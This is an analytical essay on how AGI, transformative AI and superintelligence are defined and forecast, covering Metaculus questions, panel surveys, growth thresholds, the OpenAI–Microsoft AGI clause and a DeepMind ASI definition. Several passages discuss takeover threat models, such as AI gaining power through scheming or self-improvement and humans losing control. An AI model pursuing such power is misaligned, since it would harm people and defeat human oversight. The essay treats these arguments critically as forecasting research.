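Under a loose enough definition, some experts think the event has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The survey defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it wasn't trained for, and 22.3 per cent of respondents said such a system exists. This definition requires "a wide range" of tasks, whereas the AI Impacts definition requires every task, so it is much easier to meet. But the Cybernews survey took place almost two years later, after a great deal of progress, so we can't attribute the whole difference to wording.

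### Two lists of tests on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, replaces the general description with a list of tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required one unified system to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person
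- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve by common sense
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus now calls a system that passes these tests "weakly general". The old title would have made the same forecast sound far more momentous.

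A separate Metaculus question covers the "first general" AI system, which must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to identify the machine and can send it images and audio. The system also needs robotic skills, such as assembling a model car, and expertise across many fields, according to Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*. These tests are mostly harder than those for the weakly general system, and the forecast date is later, as expected. In late July 2026, the median forecasts were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one, with between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on each.

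An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, with 1,523 forecasters, gives October 2027 for the weakly general system and July 2032 for the general one. It links to a question about how long after weak AGI the first *superintelligent* AI will appear, where the median forecast was 42.2 months. Adding this to the first date gives spring 2031, so the forecasts seem to put superintelligence more than a year before general AI. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, and different people may have answered each question. But the order could make sense, because a system could be superintelligent at intellectual work and still be unable to assemble a model car.

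The forecast date for the weakly general system is now ten months later than in that copy, although AI improved rapidly in the meantime. The way Metaculus settles the question may be part of the reason. Someone has to demonstrate a single system that meets all four criteria, or its developers have to state credibly that it could. Forecasters therefore have to predict whether anyone will teach a leading model to play an Atari game from 1984, as well as whether the model could learn it.

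Critics of the Metaculus question object that each test is narrow and that a system could pass all four without being good at anything else. Defenders reply that this is why Metaculus requires a single system that can explain its reasoning on an exam problem and describe what it sees in the game. This requirement does rule out four specialised programs joined together, but we still wouldn't know how well the system would do at a fifth task.

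### Forecasting what a panel will agree on

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this will happen if it does.

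AGI here means a system on sale that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote in the same article has a different definition, under which the system must beat the *top* human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.)

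The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80 per cent and, if it comes, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave 80 per cent and 2047. Because these dates assume that agreement happens, the experts' answers do not imply an even chance of AGI by 2050. If we treat their medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent. The experts' conditional figures were 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, which puts that point at around 2057.

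Panellists are also forecasting the panel's own judgement. If a system met the definition in 2040 and the panel took five years to accept that it had, the correct forecast would be 2045. This is easy to overlook, as an earlier set of results shows. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented these estimates as the probabilities of the three kinds of progress, which the institute corrected after readers objected. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, should answer 25 per cent for "rapid" even though she thinks there is no chance of it.

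This complication gives the institute a forecasting target that a panel vote can settle, even if people dispute for decades whether AGI exists.

The same panel also forecast a narrower target, the length of software task that AI can complete with 80 per cent success. The research organisation METR measures this length by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. Forecasters can find out within months that they may have been too cautious about a performance-based target like this one, while those who forecast agreement about AGI may have to wait until 2050.

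### How a definition can carry a conclusion

People also use definitions of superintelligence to estimate danger. They multiply the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by the chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. This works only if "superintelligence" means the same thing in both probabilities.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 0.6 probability that developers build a system that beats human experts on a large battery of tests. If they do, there is a 0.2 probability that the system could overpower humanity. If it could, there is a 0.7 probability that catastrophe follows. Catastrophe can't happen in any other way, and no system that fails the tests could overpower humanity. We could define superintelligence by the test results or by the ability to overpower humanity.

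| Meaning of "superintelligence" | Chance that it exists | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats experts on the tests | 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.084 |
| Could overpower humanity | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.084 |
| The first meaning, then the second | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

Either definition gives 8.4 per cent if we stick to it. Someone who takes 0.6 from the first row and 0.7 from the second gets 42 per cent, five times too high, because the 0.2 has dropped out. Each of his two numbers is correct under some definition, which makes the mistake hard to spot. (The reverse switch, 0.12 × 0.14, gives about 1.7 per cent, which is five times too low.)

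The size of the error depends on how likely ability is to lead to power. If that probability were 0.95 instead of 0.2, switching definitions would inflate the estimate by only about 5 per cent. People who think power follows almost automatically from ability therefore have little reason to distinguish the two definitions, and may not notice when they switch between them. To someone who doubts that power follows, they will seem to have assumed the catastrophe in their definition.

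The 2023 survey avoids the problem by using the same definition for its date and its risk estimate. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence, then asked respondents to assume it exists and say how good or bad it would be in the long run. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent. It would be a mistake to combine the survey's date of 2047 with a risk estimate from someone who uses "superintelligence" to mean a machine that could defeat us.

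Statements in the press often leave it unclear what the speaker means by "superintelligence". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. If this is a prediction about any AI that far exceeds human experts, he needs to argue that such an AI would have that power. If godlike power is part of his definition, he needs much more evidence to say that a superintelligence is coming soon. In the Cybernews survey, where the word meant only a system considerably better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields, 5.9 per cent of respondents said that one already exists, evidently without believing that it has overpowered anybody.

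### Do published arguments make the switch?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, lead author of the 2023 survey, looked for gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. She divides the argument into three premises. The first is that superhuman AI systems are likely to be "goal-directed". The second is that, if they are, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad as an empty universe. The third is that, if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

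Grace does find that "goal-directedness" may cover several concepts. The first premise is supported by the fact that companies will want AI that pursues goals, because they can give it an objective and leave it to work out the steps. The second premise requires something much stronger, close to a system that always does whatever best serves a fixed goal and so has a reason to seize any resource that might help. Grace's counterexample is a machine built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to get houses tidied. Such a machine is goal-directed enough to sell, but the second premise gives us no reason to fear it.

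This is the same kind of mistake as in the invented example. The first premise is plausible for the weak meaning and the second for the strong one, so a forecaster still has to estimate how many systems that fit the weak meaning also fit the strong one.

In the argument that Grace describes, "superhuman" refers only to ability. She uses the word for systems "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". Power comes up only in the third premise, which the argument supports with reasons. AI might gain power quickly, by designing new technology, by clever scheming or by improving itself in a rapid cycle, or gradually, because greater intelligence would bring it more money and influence than people have. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also treats this step separately, in a chapter called "We'd Lose". The charge that these arguments build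 the catastrophe into a definition is therefore mostly unfair, although readers who remember only the book's title could easily read it into the definition themselves.

Grace has many doubts about whether the reasons are good enough. She thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. So we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat cleverer than one person to match what a whole society can do. The machine might also lack property, legal rights and anyone's trust.

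Some of her points support the opposing view. She guesses that AI will be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge. She also thinks much depends on the total amount of intellectual work AI can do. If all AI systems together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over, but they probably could if they were as capable as a million human civilisations. A definition that compares one system with one expert leaves out the number of copies, which may matter more than how clever each copy is.

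Defenders of the step can reply that "nearly all cognitive tasks" includes persuasion, military planning and running a company. A system that far exceeds everyone at these is much more likely to gain power than one that does well in written exams, so 0.2 may be far too low. This is fair, but a battery that really tested those skills would be harder to pass, so anyone who raises the 0.2 for this reason should also lower the 0.6.

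## The case for defining advanced AI by its effects

If our worry is what AI will do to the world, we can define advanced AI by its effects from the start, instead of moving from test scores to consequences halfway through an argument. Several of the best-known definitions do this. The people who wrote them deliberately didn't describe the machine, because they thought many different machines could have the effects they cared about.

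### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky wanted a definition that would help the grant-maker Open Philanthropy decide what to fund. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he called AI "transformative" if it causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He judged causes by how many people they affect and how deeply, so he began with the biggest changes in history and asked whether AI could match them.

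An AI system could be transformative without being conscious or having most human abilities. If it could read the scientific literature, think of hypotheses and design experiments, it might speed up science enormously while being useless at everything else. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence would exclude such a system because it requires superiority in practically every field. LessWrong's entry *Transformative AI* likewise uses "superintelligence" to describe what a system is capable of and "transformative AI" to describe its effects on humanity.

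The short definition leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a longer one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
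- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

The second condition is barely about effects, because we could check it by giving a system the tasks and comparing the costs, even if no employer had ever bought the system. It helps that Karnofsky fixed the year whose jobs count. If machines took over most of today's jobs and people found new ones, we would have to redo a test based on "current jobs" for the new jobs.

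Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the long one would quite likely meet the short one. This is a forecast that ability will lead to effects, and because he kept it separate from the definitions, people can argue with it.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would be. Muehlhauser reported the same year, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people misunderstood the definition unless they already knew Open Philanthropy's work. He suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller, had confused them. He therefore charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution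 was far larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars. The chart shows roughly how big a change he had in mind, but it doesn't set a threshold.

Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that the effects did not have to happen by then, as long as they were more or less "locked in". A funder who wants to act in time has good reason to include effects that are still to come. But nobody can observe that a transition has become inevitable, so including them gives up the main advantage of an effect-based definition, which is that historians can observe that a transition has happened.

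### PASTA

Five years later, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky proposed a narrower target, which he called a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many working together. He hoped the new term would avoid some of the arguments about AGI, since something narrower than AGI could change the world just as much.

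He reasoned that innovation depends on the number of minds working on it, and that the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could make copies of themselves and run at higher speeds. More systems would have more ideas, including ideas for making more and better systems. For this to work, the systems would only need to be as good as people at making more PASTA, not cleverer than them.

Much then depends on the words "essentially all". In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky thought his argument was most vulnerable to the possibility that AI could automate only 99 per cent of the work. If a research project takes 100 weeks, one step after another, and AI reduces 99 of them to nothing, the project takes one week and research is 100 times as fast. If AI can do only 90 of the weeks, research is ten times as fast. Either speedup would be very large, but making the AI better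 at the steps it already does would bring no further gain, because all the remaining time would be spent on work done by people.

### Growth thresholds

Other definitions use economic growth. We can compare Nordhaus's and Davidson's thresholds with Christiano's test for a slow takeoff by converting them all into doubling times.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
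| Christiano's slower doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Nordhaus's Singularity | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's faster doubling | 100% | 1 year |

At 3 per cent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even the lowest of these thresholds is far from ordinary growth.

A growth rate alone can mislead after a disaster. If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year, growth would be 36 per cent, but the world would still be poorer than before the war. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's definition, which Cunningham also collects, avoids this problem by requiring output to exceed 130 per cent of its highest value in any earlier year.

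Christiano's test is about the order of events. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and he expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one as well. This is still very fast compared with Bostrom's categories, which AI Impacts quotes alongside the test and in which a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries. Christiano's version captures whether people would get a warning. If takeoff is slow in his sense, several years of unprecedented growth will be visible in the statistics before the most extreme changes arrive.

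However, AI could improve gradually and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose that everything else stays at 100, and AI's output grows tenfold every year, from 0.2 to 2, 20 and then 200. Total output goes from 100.2 to 102, 120 and then 300. It more than doubles in the last year, after growing by only about a fifth in the previous two years. Under that test, this is a fast takeoff, even though AI's output grew at the same rate throughout. If AI's output only doubled each year, total output would never quite double in a single year, and the takeoff would be slow. In this simple model, the takeoff is fast if AI's output grows more than about threefold each year.

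The test may not show whether a laboratory made a sudden breakthrough, but it does show how much warning we had from the economic statistics.

### What we gain and lose by waiting for effects

The best argument for defining advanced AI by its effects is that governments have to deal with those effects. A minister planning unemployment benefits needs to know how many people will lose their jobs. If a mediocre system replaces half of the country's call-centre workers while a brilliant one sits unused, the mediocre one matters more to her.

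Definitions based on effects also don't depend on how the AI works. Growth of 20 per cent a year would be just as important whether it came from a thousand small programs working together or from one huge neural network.

Effects are also harder to fake than test scores. Training a system on problems similar to those in a test may raise its score without making it more useful for anything else. Nobody can raise world output by 20 per cent that way. The argument is much weaker for narrower effects, because a company can increase its profits by raising prices, or gain users by giving its product away.

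The disadvantage of defining advanced AI by its effects is that a regulator trying to prevent something irreversible can't wait for those effects to appear. The worst effects could also come before the economic ones. A small group could use AI to seize power, or lose control of the AI, while economic growth was still 3 per cent, so anyone relying on growth as a warning sign would get no warning.

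Another problem is that effects depend on much more than the AI. Suppose two countries have access to the same system. One lets it prescribe medicine and run warehouses, and has plenty of capital to build them, while the other forbids both. The system might transform the first country and barely change the second. It is right to count these differences if we want to know what is happening to a country. But a developer can't tell whether his system is transformative without knowing who will use it and under which laws.

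Economic output is an imperfect measure even of the economy, because it can almost completely hide an enormous difference in technology. Suppose that people spend half of their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and always buy the same quantity of one relative to the other. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the money buys almost twice as much.

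Ajeya Cotra's 2026 milestones, which Cunningham excerpts, are meant to separate the contribution of AI from that of people. They are based on what would happen to a sector of the economy if we removed one or the other. AI reaches "adequacy" when it can just about keep the sector going alone, "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase productivity. For example, a research laboratory that makes 100 discoveries a year has passed parity if it would make 40 without AI and 55 without people. This is a better way to describe what AI contributes, but no laboratory is likely to operate without people for a year to measure it, so we would have to estimate the numbers.

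### The 100-billion-dollar test

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that Microsoft would help sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft's commercial rights would end when AGI arrived, which gave them a practical reason to define AGI. OpenAI's charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

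In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft included a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder, this test applied in addition to the requirement about outperforming humans, so a profitable system that did only a few jobs wouldn't have been enough.

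The figure makes sense as a way to protect investors, but much less sense as a measure of intelligence. Microsoft had put in about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to planning documents from that time reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A company could earn $100 billion from a fairly ordinary chatbot with enough advertising, or nothing from a brilliant system if a competitor gave away an equally good one.

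The words "ability to generate" also make the test harder to apply. If OpenAI had needed to earn the money, an accountant could have checked whether it had. Judging its ability to earn the money requires predicting future customers and prices, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in that prediction. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Futurism, OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI upon releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had reportedly considered the AGI clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the beginning.

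In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel did so or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also announced a limit based on an observable feature. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, thresholds on computing power would apply to the models. The companies didn't publish the criteria the panel would use.

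Six months later they dropped the idea. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

The companies replaced the definition with two dates and a sum of money, which anyone can check without knowing anything about AI. They may have had other commercial reasons for the change, and Microsoft emphasised flexibility and predictability. But they preferred a contract that didn't need a definition of AGI, even though they had billions of dollars at stake and a strong incentive to find a workable one.

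### Is there a milestone at all?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden large effects, so businesses and governments would learn very little about what to do from a company's announcement that it had built AGI. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose first test explosion was unmistakable and made it immediately clear what such a bomb would do to a city.

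Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explains why they expect a delay. Researchers first develop a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people learn to use the products and reorganise their work. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around the new motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for the same reason, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are careful.

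They also think discussions of superintelligence pay too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they think people owe their power more to accumulated technology than to individual brilliance. An AI's power similarly depends on what we connect it to and what we permit it to do. We can restrict both even if we can't limit how clever it is.

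This is a good reason to study effects, but also to avoid classifying systems by them. If most of the effect depends on hospitals, factories and laws, calling an AI "transformative" gives it credit for much of what people did.

Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that AI was already spreading much faster than the comparison with older technologies suggests, because professionals had started using chatbots for work without waiting for institutional approval. An AI company can move even faster when it uses AI for its own research, since it is both the developer and the customer, and slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't hold it back. However, fast early use is compatible with slow economic effects, since a doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without the hospital changing how it works.

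Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay with members of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody developed "strong AGI", and that it would stop being one if this happened in the near future. On this view, present systems may take decades to have their full effect, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but a sufficiently capable system could still be an exception. The two groups now disagree mainly about whether and when anyone will build one.

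Economists have been working on the same question. In the passages Cunningham excerpts, Charles Jones (2026) expects automation to accelerate growth, but only slowly until AI has taken over the vast majority of the economy's "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. Davidson and three co-authors (2026) argue that growth would become explosive anyway if two feedback loops were together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one, better technology helps to produce still better technology, and in the other, a richer economy can invest more. Neither paper settles how quickly AI will spread, but each identifies something we could measure, such as which tasks still need people.

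### Pairing an early feature with a later effect

We can define a score to check today and, separately, the later effect that we care about, then find out whether the score predicts the effect. OpenAI's safety framework already pairs a leading indicator with a lagging one for AI that improves itself.

In customer service, the early sign could be the share of 1,000 real enquiries, none of them in the training data, that a system resolves without human help. The later effect could be staff hours per enquiry two years afterwards. Before looking at the results, researchers would write down a prediction, for example that each rise of ten percentage points in the share resolved will reduce those hours by 5 per cent.

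One way to test whether higher AI scores lead to fewer staff hours is to compare many kinds of work and see whether hours fell most where scores had risen most. Tracking the two over time isn't enough, because AI scores have risen almost every year and will correlate with anything else that has a steady trend, even if the two are unrelated. A better test would be for companies to introduce the system in some offices a year before others, choosing the offices at random. The difference between the offices would then show the effect of the system, separate from changes in wages and demand that affected them all.

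If the prediction failed, the test enquiries may have been too easy, or the system may have worked well but most offices hardly used it. The researchers could find out which by looking at the offices that used it for everything. If staff hours fell there as predicted, the score was a good guide to what the system could do, and slow adoption explains why the prediction failed overall. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about more or less the same question, but here it is small enough to resolve.

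The method is least reliable for the largest effects. A score that has predicted savings of 5 or 10 per cent in call centres may not predict an industrial revolution, and there have been too few industrial revolutions to test whether it can.

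## What verbal definitions of superintelligence leave open

We can use test scores to judge whether a system is a superintelligence only if the definition specifies what to compare. Most definitions are a single sentence. To apply one, we need to know which tasks count, which humans the system has to beat and by how much, and how much time, equipment and money each side may use.

### Which tasks, which humans and by how much

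In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). His 1998 definition compared the machine with the best human brains, but in 2014 he referred only to "humans".

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines superintelligence, or "AI++", as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book, define it as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and "steering" (bringing about chosen outcomes), wherever there is much room to improve on human performance.

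A stricter definition requires the system, in every cognitive domain, to either beat all humans by a significant margin or achieve the best possible performance. The second option covers games such as noughts and crosses, where nobody can beat a careful human.

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call for a ban with more than 71,000 signatures, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition in the campaign's press release, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, requires only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks.

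Suppose researchers divide cognitive work into 100 kinds of task and test a new system on all of them. It is far better than the best human at 70 and slightly better than the best human at 25. At one, noughts and crosses, it plays perfectly but can only draw against a careful opponent. At the remaining four, such as keeping track of who is who in a crowded home video, it does worse than an average adult.

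| Definition | Tasks | Humans | Margin | Does the system pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | "Humans" | Great | Depends which humans |
| Chalmers | Intelligence overall | The most intelligent | As from mouse to human | Unclear without a scale |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Almost all prediction and steering | Any | Much more capable | No |
| Domain by domain | All cognitive domains | All | Significant, or perfect performance | No |
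| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Essentially all cognitive tasks | All | Significant | No |
| Future of Life Institute | Most cognitive tasks | All | Any | Yes |

Bostrom's definition could be read as including or excluding the system. At 25 of the tasks, the system is only slightly better than the best human, but presumably far better than an ordinary adult.

The last two rows come from the same campaign, which wants to prohibit developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The text people signed, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, doesn't define superintelligence, so someone who wants to ban our imagined system and someone who would allow it could both have signed in good faith.

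In the press release, the actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" result in a power that we could neither understand nor control. Neither of the campaign's wordings implies this. Like Kokotajlo's remark about godlike power, Fry's claim is a prediction that has to be argued for separately.

None of the six wordings mentions cost. If our system needed a week and $50,000 of electricity to do what a person does in an hour, the answers in the table would stay the same, although almost nobody would pay for it to do the work. AI Impacts avoided this problem in its surveys by requiring machines to work more cheaply than people. The wordings don't mention tools either. If the humans may use search engines and other AI models, the system might be far better than the best of them at only 30 tasks instead of 70. Chalmers partly addresses time by stipulating that an increase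 in speed alone doesn't count as an increase in intelligence.

### Google DeepMind's comparison with teams of experts

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives more specific definitions. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence, or ASI, must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all areas of human activity. This rules out systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go.

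Under this definition, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. A group of this size is comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

Genewein and colleagues chose groups as the comparison because one AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and comparing it with a single person would mean deciding whether it was one competitor or millions. Their human "collective" also stands for the best result people could hypothetically achieve, whether from a large team or one individual. For example, 20,000 people writing a sonnet together would get in each other's way, so the system has to beat the best poet.

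Genewein and colleagues fixed the technology available to people at its 2010 level because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep moving the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that people starting with 2010 technology could not do this in ten years.

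The experts could still build narrower AI, however. Real researchers started with 2010 technology and by the end of 2020 had built AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes far better than earlier programs. They had help from a chip industry with many more than tens of thousands of employees, so the hypothetical team might not get as far. But at predicting protein shapes, an ASI might have to beat something like AlphaFold 2, not just people with laboratory equipment.

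Fixing the date also means that a system could pass without making people unnecessary. It might beat 20,000 experts with 2010 tools but lose to 100 experts who use the best AI models of 2026. Cotra's "supremacy", the point at which removing the people would increase productivity, is a more direct test of whether people are still needed. It needs no cut-off date, but a system could lose its status without changing, because people had found a better way to work with it.

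Even the detailed version gives no number for "virtually all" and apparently allows the system to use any amount of money and electricity. The report's summary mentions only "thousands" of experts working for "years", so we should treat the larger figures as an illustration rather than an exact threshold.

Genewein and colleagues prefer a coarse description of superintelligence. They think of intelligence as a continuum, in the spirit of the Legg-Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks. A continuum has no natural boundary between AGI and ASI, but their report doesn't need an exact one. It discusses possible routes from AGI to ASI, such as more computing power, new algorithms and large groups of AIs, and this only requires the two levels to be far apart.

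This is a good reason for a research report to be imprecise. An imprecise definition would not help OpenAI and Microsoft, whose contract once gave them a financial incentive, worth billions of dollars, to disagree about where the line was.

### Could anyone run the comparison?

Nobody could run this test as described. Hiring 20,000 experts for ten years at $150,000 a year each would cost $30 billion for a single problem. The experts would also have to forget everything discovered since 2010. Genewein and colleagues concede that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks". They also doubt that we would easily recognise an ASI if we had one, and are certain that we wouldn't if we gave it only mundane tasks.

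History might provide the human side of the comparison more easily. We could take a research field as it was in 2010, ask the system to make ten years of progress, and compare the results with what the field had achieved by 2020. But a system trained on papers from those years has already been given the answers. Its developer could train another version only on text from before 2010, but that would be a different system, trained on much less data.

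Testing a system on unsolved problems avoids this difficulty. If tens of thousands of specialists have worked on a problem for more than ten years without success, and a system solves it in a month, it has outperformed a group of roughly the right size that had better tools than those of 2010. We would learn less if the system failed, since the problem may have no solution.

Even a long list of such successes wouldn't cover "virtually all tasks". The easiest successes to verify are those with a definite answer, such as proofs of mathematical conjectures, but much of human activity, like running a school well for ten years, has no definite answer to check. Genewein and colleagues suggest open-ended goals such as general scientific progress as one way to test superhuman systems, but they note that feedback would be rare and evaluation slow. They regard the design of a finite, practical test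 of *general* superhuman intelligence as an unsolved problem.

### The objection that intelligence has no single scale

Some philosophers think the experiment has a deeper problem than the resources it would require, because there may be nothing for it to measure. Chalmers's mouse comparison requires us to rank minds and also to say how far apart they are.

Suppose a superintelligence must exceed the cleverest human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If an intelligence test gives the mouse 1 point and the human 100, the gap is 99 points, so a superintelligence needs 199. If we instead use the base-10 logarithm of the score, the mouse gets 0 and the human gets 2. A superintelligence then needs 4, which is 10,000 points on the original test. Both scales rank all test-takers in the same order, but the second threshold is about fifty times as high as the first when measured in the original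 points.

Chalmers acknowledges that his argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. He accepts that someone might question both assumptions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals by using information, and call it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weigh them. We could invent a formula that gives some system an overall intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different number.

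Two reasonable ways of weighting the same scores can rank a system and a person differently. If a system scores 95 for mathematics and 30 for visual understanding, and a person scores 50 and 80, then giving mathematics 70 per cent of the weight puts the system ahead by 75.5 to 59. Giving visual understanding 70 per cent puts the person ahead by 71 to 49.5.

This matters less when we compare people with each other, if those who do well at one kind of puzzle tend to do well at others. We may then be able to infer something about a person's other abilities from an IQ score. But we can't assume that the same correlations hold in a machine, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect that they often won't. They describe AI as "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and can make surprising errors even where it is otherwise excellent.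 For example, an image classifier may identify objects correctly under a huge range of conditions but fail on a picture with changes too small for us to see. They compare such errors to human optical illusions, which we don't usually take as proof that people are stupid.

Their objection is a serious problem for Chalmers's definition, but much less of one for definitions that compare systems with humans task by task. A system that beat every human at every task would score higher under any formula that gave each task a positive weight, so we wouldn't need to agree on a scale.

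The problem returns when a definition uses "virtually all" instead of "all", because we then have to count tasks. Our imagined system did badly at four of 100 kinds of task. If the researchers had divided those four into 40 narrower kinds, the same system would have beaten all humans at 95 out of 136, or about 70 per cent.

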